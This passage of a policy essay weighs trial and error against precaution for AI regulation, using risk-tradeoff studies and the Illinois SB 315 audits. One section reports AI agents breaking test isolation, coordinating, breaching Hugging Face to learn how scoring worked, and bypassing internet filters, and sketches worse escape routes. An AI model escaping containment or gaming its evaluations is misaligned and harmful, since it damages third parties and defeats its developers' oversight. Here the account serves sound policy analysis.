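Short also objects that companies pursue their short-term interests, which don't reliably lead to the kind of trial that makes everyone safer, and that Wildavsky says little about who bears the harm. In *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, Rothenberg (1993) examined four parts of the case: the choice between anticipation and resilience, the effect of wealth on health, the market as a means of trial and error, and the fairness of adding up gains and losses across people. He was left considerably sceptical that less regulation and a freer market would increase safety.

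Martin Katzman's friendly review of Wildavsky's book in the Cato Institute's *Book Reviews* raises two important objections, though he calls them quibbles. He argues that good risk management uses both anticipation and resilience, and that anticipation works well for familiar technologies whose failures aren't catastrophic. He is also surprised that Wildavsky attacks the American system of injury lawsuits. Wildavsky thought that courts had turned it into a form of regulation, with liability so strict that it deterred useful products. Katzman sees it as a means of resilience because it spreads the losses from accidents, and he thinks people are least willing to accept a technology that benefits many but concentrates its harms on a few. This is a problem for anyone who opposes both AI rules and AI liability, since compensating the injured is part of what makes trial and error tolerable.

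### Four conditions

Wildavsky treated trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers in order to avoid large ones. It is possible to say more exactly when this works by breaking up *L*, the loss from allowing a model that turns out to be dangerous:

*L* = *h* × *d* + *P* − *V*

Here *h* is the harm per day, *d* the number of days until someone notices the problem and stops it, *P* the irreversible harm, and *V* the value of the lesson. Trial and error is a good strategy if *h*, *d* and *P* are small and *V* is large.

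The number of days before a harm is found and stopped can matter more than the daily harm. If a faulty device injures one person a day and its maker recalls it after ten days, it has injured ten people. If a solvent gives one worker a day a cancer that takes 20 years to appear, about 7,300 workers will get cancer even if its use stops when the first tumour appears. Chlorofluorocarbons, which Katzman lists among the technologies that worry pessimists, are a real example of delayed detection. Industry had used them since the 1930s. Chemists worked out from theory in 1974 that they could destroy ozone, and scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Theory revealed the danger before experience did, which supports Short's complaint that Wildavsky put too much weight on learning by use and too little on basic science.

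The value of the lesson, *V*, is zero if nobody survives to use it, and close to zero if the next product fails in a different way. Wildavsky assumed that each generation of a technology teaches engineers about the next.

The rule of sacrifice also depends on parts failing independently. Wildavsky noted that backups and competitors protect a system only under this condition, and Short points out that large, tightly connected systems often don't meet it. For example, Boin and colleagues note that the internet needs the power grid, while operators control the grid over the internet. Similarly, if many firms run their operations on the same AI model, a fault in that model could disrupt all of them at once, so they would protect the system less than independent competitors would.

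The same conditions apply to rules, whose mistakes are often as invisible as Tommy's death. Old rules also tend to stay in place. The policy analyst Adam Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that the US government had never updated 68% of its federal regulations. Rules are easier to correct if they have an expiry date or require officials to publish what they have refused and why.

### The case for letting AI developers learn

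Thierer took much of his approach to technology from Wildavsky and is a leading advocate of applying it to AI. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts this with a "mother, may I" approach to policy. He expects most algorithmic failures to be mundane and hard to foresee, and he argues that developers can correct faults as they find them because they are constantly changing their systems. He adds that rules written in advance can miss the harms that actually occur, because those harms become apparent only in use. He would rely on lawsuits, product recalls, consumer protection law and voluntary standards.

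Like Wildavsky, Thierer makes an exception, reserving the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". The "or" makes this exception wide, since a catastrophic harm could qualify even if it were neither immediate nor probable. He says autonomous weapons already qualify. But R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his position as letting experiments go ahead unless the technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", which would leave out most fears about future systems. A critic of AI rules who relies on Thierer needs to say which standard they accept.

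Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, favour resilience for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and reorganise around them. That gives people time to notice problems. Because experts disagree deeply about the risks, the two want governments to choose policies that would help in many possible futures, such as funding research on risks, monitoring how AI fails and strengthening ordinary defences like cybersecurity. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations, partly because that creates single points of failure. Wildavsky had a similar fear about concentrated risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor's version of resilience requires governments to do quite a lot, including some things on the lowest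 rung of the ladder of AI rules, such as incident reporting.

Recovering from a shock takes equipment, training and money set aside beforehand. Critics of precaution sometimes overlook this when they use "resilience" to mean leaving things alone. Boin and colleagues recall Hurricane Katrina, which was predicted but for which neither the authorities nor the people of New Orleans were able to prepare.

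A related argument for waiting is that regulators will know more later, which is often true. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect AI to be unusually difficult to regulate effectively compared with earlier technologies, and a government that writes detailed rules too early may aim them at the wrong danger. But their example of bad forecasting also shows how waiting can be risky. For over a decade, forecasters predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year. At that rate, an official who waits three years for a better forecast has to deal with an industry about twice the size.

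Waiting to regulate helps only if someone is collecting information about the risks, the information arrives before the harm does, and the government can still act on it. Developers have reasons to withhold some of what they know about their models' failures, so the argument for waiting is also a fairly good argument for compulsory disclosure in the meantime.

### If the first serious failure is the last

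Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that trial and error cannot work for dangers that might end human civilisation, because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. Applied to AI, the worry is that a system much more capable than people might resist correction, so that the first serious failure would leave nobody able to build a better one. In the formula, *P* is enormous and *V* is zero. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, makes a related point by comparing superintelligent AI with the plague in medieval Venice. The Venetians didn't know that a bacterium caused the disease, but they knew that something was spreading it, and such partial knowledge allows some analysis of a risk. An AI much more powerful than humanity is less well understood than the plague was, but he thinks it is also less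 suited to resilience.

Most defenders of trial and error would accept Bostrom's logic but dispute whether it applies to AI. They expect weaker systems to fail first, in ways that people survive, and developers to fix the causes before they build stronger systems. If so, caution now would keep developers from learning from the least harmful failures.

Trial and error works only if the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. A model that is too weak to hide its misbehaviour gives its developers plenty of evidence. If a stronger model doesn't show the same behaviour, the developers may have fixed it, or the model may have become better at hiding it, and the test results might look equally clean either way. People can therefore look at the same record of minor accidents and disagree completely about what it implies, depending on whether they expect small failures to give warning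 of large ones.

### The Hugging Face breach as a lesson

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the best available test of these views, because it was a serious failure of prevention from which people recovered. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities. METR (August 2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

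The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it publicly on 16 July, and on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and coverage in Fortune. OpenAI, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published detailed reports on 26 August.

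Wildavsky's admirers can fairly count this as a lot of learning in a short time. Hugging Face learned that its defences had failed, and OpenAI learned that its isolation had. Outside researchers learned that hundreds of agents could cooperate in an attack without human instruction. Ten days after OpenAI traced the breach, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's accident led Anthropic to check its own records. The delay since April also shows that such errors can go undisclosed for months.

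It is less clear whether OpenAI fully learned the lesson. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August. But on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the filters on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). This second containment failure came exactly two months after OpenAI had traced the first. It was much smaller, and OpenAI stopped the run.

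The breach is also a problem for two of the arguments above. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give society time, but this model had no customers yet, so the speed of adoption made no difference. Thierer would rather have developers find faults by experiment than have officials guess at them, but here the experiment itself harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice works if one part fails while the others hold, but the agents weren't independent of one another, and more than half of them took part in the breach.

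By Wildavsky's own conditions, this was probably a case for anticipation. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems look for ways to game whatever scores them, and engineers know how to cut a test environment off from outside networks. But OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents, and learned that it hadn't only from the accident. That suggests having someone try to break the isolation before the test starts, which is the kind of small, reversible trial Wildavsky recommended.

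People might have learned nothing from the breach if the agents had hidden their traces well enough that neither company noticed, or had copied themselves to computers outside OpenAI's control, where OpenAI could have found them without being able to stop them. The same might have happened if they had attacked something needed for recovery, such as the power grid, or had done irreversible damage in under nine days, the time OpenAI took to connect the attack with its own test. None of this requires a superintelligence, although more capable systems could do each of these things more easily.

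A regulator can act on these differences without stopping development. It could require developers to have outsiders check the isolation of dangerous tests, keep logs that the agents can't alter, and report breaches within days. These rules would reduce *d* and *P* and raise *V*. They would delay few benefits because they apply to tests, not ordinary products. The case for stopping the tests altogether depends on judging that the next failure could be too fast or too well hidden for any of these measures to help. The July breach makes such a failure easier to imagine, but it was not an example of one.

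## Listing the risks that a rule creates and removes

A rule that makes developers let outsiders check their dangerous AI tests may create risks that are not obvious. When a rule required children's pyjamas to resist fire, manufacturers treated them with a chemical called Tris, which raised the children's risk of some cancers. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener wrote *Risk versus Risk* (1995) to help officials find such side effects before a rule takes effect. In 2001 Graham became head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

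### Four kinds of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| | The same people bear the new harm | Other people bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of harm | Offset: after a ban on cyclamates, a sweetener suspected of causing cancer, consumers turned to saccharin, which scientists suspected too | Transfer: removing asbestos from a school protects the pupils, but the removal workers breathe the fibres |
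| Different type of harm | Substitution: Tris protected children from fire and exposed them to cancer | Transformation: closing a reactor protects its neighbours from radiation, but people near coal plants breathe more smoke |

Assessing an offset takes only subtraction. If a ban prevents 100 cancers and the replacement causes 30 in the same group, the net effect is 70 fewer cancers. Assessing a substitution takes a common measure, because somebody has to compare, for example, a cancer decades from now with a child's death in a fire. Transfers and transformations also raise a question of fairness that adding up the risks doesn't settle. Even if removing asbestos prevented more deaths than it caused, the workers removing it would bear a risk for other people's benefit.

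Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, sort the same cases by how directly the rule causes the harm. The protective measure itself may be harmful, as with Tris. People may also switch to a dangerous replacement, take less care because they feel safe (a "lulling effect"), or become poorer and therefore, on a disputed theory, less healthy. How directly the rule causes the harm is a good guide to how far to trust a claim, because an official can test pyjamas for carcinogens, but it is much harder to establish that a rule made people careless.

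Put as a procedure, the method has five steps:

1. Name the target risk and estimate how much the rule would reduce it, compared with what would happen without the rule.
2. Ask what the people affected will do instead.
3. For each response, work out who might be harmed and how.
4. Estimate the sizes of the gains and losses, in the same unit if possible.
5. Look for a version of the rule that leaves less total risk.

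The last step matters most to Graham and Wiener, who want officials to find "risk superior" options instead of abandoning rules that have side effects. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's (1996) review of their book, describes the results of some of its cases. Eating more fish exposes people to toxins that may cause cancer, but this risk is tiny compared with the reduction in heart disease. Putting less chlorine in drinking water could prevent some cancers, but the extra disease from contaminated water would probably be much worse.

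One rule can also produce several tradeoffs. Graham's own chapter concerns American fuel-economy standards. Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive more and burn some of the fuel the rule was supposed to save. New cars cost more, so people keep their old ones longer. Manufacturers also made cars smaller, which made crashes more dangerous. Graham thought this was the most serious effect.

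Finding a countervailing risk does not show that a rule is bad. Rascoff and Revesz cite a study in which 3.7% of hospital stays led to an injury caused by treatment, and 14% of those injuries were fatal. That is about one death in every 200 stays, but few people would conclude that hospitals should close.

Graham and Wiener also explain why officials overlook these effects. The people harmed may be scattered, or outside the agency's legal responsibility. Recent and visible disasters get more attention than slow ones. Laws often require an agency to deal with one danger and ignore the rest, and Esty mostly blames Congress for this. He finds the book's main advice, to "treat the whole patient", too abstract to be useful, and prefers Justice Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small group of experts with authority across agencies. For AI, the people most easily overlooked are probably those who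 would have used a model that never appeared, and people abroad who have no vote on the rule.

### Two measured cases

Before the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, nuclear power supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity. Afterwards the country's reactors stopped operating, and power companies burned more fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose, especially in regions that had depended more on nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate the effects of the higher prices. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The paper estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities that held 28% of the population.

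Researchers project that radiation from the Fukushima accident will eventually cause about 130 deaths, and the evacuation caused an estimated 1,232, for a total of about 1,360. Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher electricity prices after the accident probably killed more people than that over four years. Their conclusion depends on extrapolating to the whole country, because they estimate only 1,280 deaths in the cities they studied. If other places responded in the same way, the prices caused about 4,600 deaths. Rural households may have been less sensitive to electricity prices, since many heat with kerosene, but rural populations are also older and so may be more vulnerable to cold.

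The government also urged people to save electricity after the accident. If people turned down their heating because of these appeals, the study may overstate the number of deaths caused by prices. That would matter less for the question of whether closing the reactors caused deaths, because the closures caused the shortage that led to the appeals.

The comparison with the accident itself is the weakest part. Closing reactors in 2012 could only prevent future accidents, and the study's comparison does not include the probability of one. The evacuation was also a precaution, and it caused about 90% of the deaths attributed to the accident. As a rough test, if each future accident killed as many people as Fukushima, the closures would have had to prevent more than three accidents in four years to prevent more deaths than they caused. That seems very unlikely, even without the deaths from extra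 air pollution, which the study does not count. A much worse accident, such as one near Tokyo, would change the result.

The Japanese deaths came about through heating bills, so the government might have prevented them by paying for poor and elderly people to heat their homes while keeping the reactors closed. A countervailing risk is often a reason to add something to a rule rather than to drop it.

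Germany closed almost half of its nuclear plants immediately after Fukushima and planned to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) uses hourly data and machine learning to estimate how power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, then compares this with how they actually ran to measure the effect of the closures. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. The paper puts the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year.

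The published version of the paper, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), puts the cost at €3 to €8 billion a year. The earlier figure of $12 billion was about €11 billion at the 2019 exchange rate, so even the top of the new range is about a quarter lower. Most of the cost still comes from air pollution. Critics of the phase-out often quote the earlier figure, which overstates what the researchers now claim.

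Estimates of this kind depend on the reconstruction of how coal plants would have run, the number of deaths that a given amount of smoke causes, and the money value placed on a death. The 2019 figures imply at least $7.6 million per death. Halving that value would make the monetary cost much smaller but would not change the number of deaths.

A simple calculation shows how dangerous the reactors would have had to be to justify closing them. If a major accident would cost €200 billion, closures that cost €3 to €8 billion a year are worthwhile only if they reduce the chance of an accident by 1.5 to 4 percentage points a year. The closed reactors would otherwise have had to have a major accident every 25 to 67 years on average. If an accident would cost €2 trillion, they would have had to have one every 250 to 667 years. By 2011, there had been two accidents of the worst class in roughly 15,000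 years of reactor operation worldwide. At that rate, the eight reactors that Germany closed first would have one about every 940 years, though this is a crude average that includes Soviet designs. Jarvis and colleagues also conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to think that the closures were worthwhile.

Both studies were possible because researchers could observe what replaced the reactors and already knew roughly how cold and smoke affect health. An equivalent study of an AI rule would need a record of which models people used before and after it, and an estimate of how much harm each model does. Such an estimate is much harder to make when the main danger is a catastrophe that has never happened.

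### Benefits that nobody was aiming for

A rule can reduce risks other than the one it targets. American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also significantly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Rascoff and Revesz call such gains ancillary benefits, and they argue that analysts of risk tradeoffs, including Graham and Wiener, systematically leave them out. If an analyst counts a rule's unintended harms but not its unintended benefits, the result will be biased against regulation.

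They think the American government's review process for rules makes this worse. An agency tends to concentrate on its own target and miss both harmful and beneficial side effects. The courts and the White House office that reviews its rules then mostly raise the harmful ones. A company that wants to avoid a rule has a reason to pay for a study of the rule's harmful side effects and a lawyer to present them, while the people who would benefit from its side effects often don't know it.

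For example, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limits on ground-level ozone, opponents argued that ozone protects people from ultraviolet rays, so reducing it would cause more cataracts and skin cancer. The agency replied that the law allowed it to consider only the harm that ozone does. In 1999 Judge Stephen Williams of the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this, saying it was "bizarre" for the agency to look at "only one half of a substance's health effects". The EPA then studied the question, and in 2001 it proposed to keep the limits because it thought the extra harm was negligible compared with the benefits. Rascoff and Revesz don't object to that kind of study, but they want officials to look just as carefully for accidental benefits.

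The arithmetic is simple. If a rule prevents *T* deaths from the target risk, adds *C* from countervailing risks and prevents *A* deaths from other causes, the number of lives it saves is

*N* = *T* + *A* − *C*

Suppose *T* is 100 deaths and *C* is 120. A critic who leaves out *A* will say that the rule kills 20 people on net. If the rule also prevents 50 deaths from other causes, then *A* is 50 and the rule saves 30 people on net.

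Whether the benefits of a real rule on mercury from American power plants exceeded its costs also depended on *A*, the ancillary benefits, although here the rule's downside was money rather than another danger. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the agency expected the rule to cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits that it could put in dollars from reducing mercury and similar pollutants were only $4 to $6 million a year. But the same equipment would also remove fine particles, and counting these raised the benefits to $37 to $90 billion. The Court ruled against the EPA because the agency had refused to consider costs when it decided to regulate, and left open whether the ancillary benefits counted.

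There are reasons to be careful with *A*. If nearly all of a rule's benefit comes from particles, a rule about particles might achieve it more cheaply. Graham and Wiener also defended leaving out ancillary benefits, on the grounds that an agency that wants its rule to survive already has a reason to advertise them, so a reviewer might reasonably concentrate on what the agency would prefer to hide. This justifies looking harder for countervailing risks, but it is not a good reason to leave a known ancillary benefit out of the total.

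Even with these benefits counted, a rule can do more harm than good. Jarvis and colleagues included the savings on nuclear waste in their 2019 analysis, and the nuclear plant closures still looked like a mistake.

### Checking what goes on the list

Hansen and Tickner took most of the 88 alleged false alarms in their review from a few books and articles, including a 1995 work by Wildavsky. He and others had claimed that acid rain was little or no threat to American forests. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, so Hansen and Tickner classified it as a real risk.

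In other cases nobody had regulated anything. Scientists once suspected that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, for example, but governments didn't act on it.

Saccharin is one of the four cases that Hansen and Tickner accepted as genuine false alarms. The switch from cyclamates to saccharin is a standard example of a countervailing risk, and Rascoff and Revesz still described saccharin in 2002 as having been shown to cause cancer. If Hansen and Tickner are right, people who switched did not take on a new cancer risk. Critics who demand strong evidence for the target risk should also demand it for countervailing risks, since those can be false alarms too.

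It is still unclear how common real tradeoffs are, because Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms exclude them. In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), an early statement of the critics' case, Whipple concedes that nobody knew how common they were, and that many if not most safety measures work without any obvious shift in risk. So someone who proposes a rule has to check whether it will backfire but doesn't have to assume that it will.

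### A ledger for the Illinois audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), frontier model developers that earned over $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

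According to *IL SB0315*, a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, and the dangers of using models inside the company. Internal use matters because the breach of Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results.

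California and New York already require frameworks and incident reports, but not audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the addition of audits as a move from transparency to verification. The assessment should therefore focus on the audit, comparing an audited developer with one that follows the other states' laws without an audit.

| Possible effect of the audits | Side | Status |
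|---|---|---|
| Compliance effort | Cost | Evidence that it exists, since the law requires it. Its size is uncertain |
| Slower release of defensive security tools | Cost | Conjecture |
| Users moving to models that the law does not cover | Cost | Conjecture |
| Faults that auditors detect | Benefit | Some indirect evidence |
| Better security of model weights | Benefit | Conjecture |
| Public trust | Either | Conjecture |

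Compliance effort is the only downside certain to occur, and the revenue threshold limits how much it can matter. If an audit cost $5 million, for example, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest developer covered and much less for the largest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) expects developers to look for ways to combine the work with what they do for California and New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill, which suggests that at least one company subject to audits finds them acceptable. The endorsement is weak evidence about the burden on others, since a large company may not mind requirements that are harder for its smaller competitors to meet. The more serious harm would be taking security engineers away from other work, which an auditor's bill doesn't include.

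The fear about defensive tools is that a company whose model can find security holes will release it later, leaving hospitals and banks exposed for longer. This would be an offset, because the rule is meant to reduce cyberattacks, among other things, and the same organisations would suffer more of them. But the audit is an annual compliance check, not a condition for releasing a model. It would delay a release only if the company chose to wait for a clean report or if the audit occupied the people who prepare releases. A more plausible source of delay is the transparency report that the law requires before a developer releases a new frontier model, but California's law has similar reporting duties. Comparing how long developers take to release a finished model before and after 2028 would test the claim.

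Users might also move to models from smaller companies that the law doesn't cover, and some of those models may have weaker safeguards. In Germany the replacement for nuclear power was visible in the data within hours. Here it is not obvious why anyone would switch at all, since an audit doesn't change what the model does for its users. They would have a reason only if it made the model noticeably more expensive, later or more restricted. The objection is much stronger against a licence that keeps models off the market. (Whether restraint helps rival states is a separate question about governments and developers, not customers.)

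On the benefit side, the best evidence that outsiders can find faults comes from the Hugging Face breach. METR's investigators described in detail how hundreds of agents had communicated and cooperated, but they were examining a known accident. An annual auditor with no particular incident to explain may find much less, and couldn't have stopped an attack that lasted three days. Audits are more likely to find lasting problems, such as missing logs or a promised test that nobody carried out. Because audits depend on what the developer promised, a company with a vague framework could pass one without being safe.

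Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so preventing theft could be one of the law's largest benefits. The framework must cover cybersecurity, and companies may take more care if they know an outsider will check. But the audit also gives more people access to sensitive information about a company's defences, and an auditor that works for several developers would be an attractive target for spies. A careful analyst would list both effects and note that nobody has measured either for this law.

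Public trust could go on either side of the list. People benefit if an audit leads them to use a safe and useful tool they would otherwise have avoided. But if a clean report leads a hospital to skip its own checks on an unsafe model, the audit has had a lulling effect. More trust is a benefit only if the audits are reliable enough to justify it.

None of the three risks attributed to the rule looks large, and two of them may not occur. The benefits are uncertain too, but at least one follows directly from what auditors do. The objection that the rule creates more risk than it removes is therefore weak, although the case for the audits is not yet strong. The audits could still waste money, but that is a separate objection. Illinois could find out whether they are worthwhile by requiring auditors to publish what they found, what the developer changed as a result, and how long the work took.

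### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count only one side. Critics of regulation do this when they list a rule's side effects but leave out its accidental benefits, and people who write rules do it too. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, point out that this wording came from the EU's medical device rules. Those rules also require that reducing risks not worsen the balance of benefits and risks, a condition the draft left out. Read literally, the draft would have required a developer to remove a small risk even if doing so made the system much less useful. The European Parliament's amendments tried to correct this by introducing reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits.

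Medical device regulation also shows what can happen when a rule forbids people to consider one side of a tradeoff. After the Commission insisted that economic considerations could play no part in decisions about risk, some consultants told their clients to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. The companies kept weighing cost against risk, but regulators could no longer see how they did it.

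Double counting is harder to spot. If an auditor finds that a company stores its model weights carelessly and the company fixes this, the ledger might list that one benefit twice, as a detected fault and as better security. The same thing happens across laws when supporters in California, New York and Illinois each claim the whole value of a framework that a developer would write once for all three. Critics make the same mistake when they add up three full compliance costs. One way to avoid it is to write down the final harm that each entry changes, such as thefts of weights per year, and merge any entries that change the same harm through the same mechanism.

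The other common mistake is to treat a conceivable risk as a measured one. "Auditing will drive users to unsafe models" and "closing reactors increased deaths from air pollution" look alike on a list, but researchers estimated the second from hourly records, while the first is a guess. An analyst can still use a guess by asking how large the effect would have to be to change the decision. If moving to an uncovered model doubled a user's risk of harm, and audits reduced the risk by 5% for everyone who stayed, the rule would increase total harm only when more than about 5% of users moved. A critic would then have to argue that audits would drive away that many users, which is a much more specific claim.

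These chains of effects have no natural end. A rule affects prices, prices affect which models people choose, and their choices affect which companies survive. Researchers on risk call the difficulty of deciding when to stop following them the "optimal stopping problem", and they have no agreed solution. At a minimum, an analyst should follow the risks that a rule creates and the risks it removes equally far. Someone who counts the users that an audit might drive away two years from now should also count the accidents that other developers might avoid by reading its results.

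## Turning the cost of a rule into lives lost

The Illinois audits might waste money, and some critics of regulation argue that wasting money also leads to deaths. When a company pays for compliance, its customers, workers or shareholders have less to spend, and some of what they give up, such as a check-up or safer tyres, might have kept them alive. A rule could therefore cause deaths without creating a new hazard or delaying a product.

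### "Richer is safer"

Wildavsky gave the idea its slogan in *Richer is Safer* (1980), where he imagined a historian from Mars studying American safety between 1870 and 1970. Nearly every increase in wealth had come with an increase in safety from accidents and disease, so the Martian would wonder why the government was now deliberately giving up wealth to remove risks. A 1981 article by Wildavsky with the same title added British data in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. The Econlib article quotes Peter Huber's estimate that a 15% rise in income improves a 45-year-old factory worker's safety about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, Wildavsky wanted risk-reducing rules to at least save more people than they kill.

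The history isn't enough to determine how many deaths a given rule would cause, because public-health measures may account for some of the improvement, as they may for the gains that Wildavsky credited to trial and error. Applying Wildavsky's test requires an estimate of the income loss that causes one additional death, which economists call the value of an induced death.

### Two ways to get the number

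The direct way to estimate how many deaths a rule's cost causes is to compare the death rates of people with different incomes. Suppose that losing $1,000 raises a person's chance of dying by 1 in 15,000. If a rule takes $1,000 from each of 15,000 people, it costs $15 million and causes one death on average.

The decision scientist Ralph Keeney built the first formal model of this kind. In *Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures* (1990), he assumed that lower income causes the higher death rates that go with it, and estimated one death for every $7.25 million in 1980 dollars. He told Reason's *Regulation* (1992) that the number was "for illustrative purposes only". In *Mortality Risks Induced by the Costs of Regulations* (1994), he suggested that the deaths might happen because people spend less on safety and health care, suffer stress after losing a job, or smoke and drink more.

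The indirect way, which the economist Kip Viscusi introduced in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (1994), does not use death rates at all. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, updated it as follows:

1. Take the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in risk. They used the US Department of Transportation's $9.4 million. It is equivalent to 100,000 people each paying $94 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death.
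2. Work out how much of an extra dollar people spend on health. Americans spend between 10.9% and 17.8% of their income on it, depending on how one counts insurance and public spending. When income rises by 1%, health spending rises by about 0.7%. Multiplying the share by 0.7 gives 7.6 to 12.5 cents of each extra dollar.
3. Divide the first number by the second. This gives $75.4 million at the higher rate of health spending and $123.2 million at the lower one.

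The reasoning is that people buy health care until a further reduction in risk isn't worth the price to them, so the last $9.4 million they spend prevents about one death. A rule has to reduce incomes by roughly ten times that amount before people spend $9.4 million less on health care.

Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999), in *The Cost-per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations*, also accounted for the effect of income on smoking, heavy drinking and inactivity, which lowered the threshold to $15 million. Broughel and Viscusi left these habits out because later research was mixed. In some studies, people smoked more when their incomes rose.

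| Estimate | Method | Threshold in 2015 dollars | Deaths induced by a $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeney (1990) | Direct | $8.1–18.8 million | 53–123 |
| Viscusi (1994) | Indirect | $84.5 million | 12 |
| Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999) | Indirect, with habits | About $25 million | About 39 |
| Broughel and Viscusi (2017) | Indirect | $75.4–123.2 million | 8–13 |

*The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* puts the threshold for 2019 at $83.1 to $133.8 million. The estimates in the table differ by a factor of about 15, so a critic can choose a published estimate that makes the loss of life look alarming.

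If *S* is the number of lives a rule saves (including any ancillary benefits), *K* its cost and *W* the threshold, the net number of lives saved is

*N* = *S* − *K* / *W*

The rule passes if *K* / *S*, its cost per life saved, is below *W*. Hahn, Lutter and Viscusi applied an earlier version of the test to 24 American rules in 2000. They estimated that most of them increased deaths, although the 24 together reduced them. With the newer threshold, few rules fail. Broughel and Viscusi looked at nine air pollution rules whose average cost was between $200,000 and $24 million per life saved, and all of them passed on those averages. (The uncertainty was wide enough that any of the nine might have saved nobody.)

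### Arsenic in drinking water

In 2001 the American government was deciding whether to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. Sunstein reports that the lower limit would cost over $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives it would save each year ranged from five to 112, because scientists disagreed about how dangerous low doses are.

The cost per life saved was therefore between $1.8 million ($200 million divided by 112) and $40 million ($200 million divided by five). Both are below $75 million, so the rule would save more lives than its cost would take, even on the pessimistic estimate. At that threshold, the cost would cause about three deaths a year. The threshold is in 2015 dollars. In 2001 prices it is roughly $56 million, which raises the estimate to nearly four deaths a year, still fewer than the five lives saved on the pessimistic estimate.

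Older thresholds give a different answer. Sunstein wrote that spending $200 million might lead to as many as 30 deaths, which is about what Keeney's threshold of $7.25 million per death implies. But Keeney's figure was in 1980 dollars, and prices had roughly doubled by 2001, so about 13 deaths would be more accurate. The same correction to the 1999 estimate gives about ten. With either corrected figure, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if it prevented only five, but would still save about 100 lives on balance if it prevented 112. The result here depends much more on how toxic arsenic is at low doses than on which of these thresholds is used.

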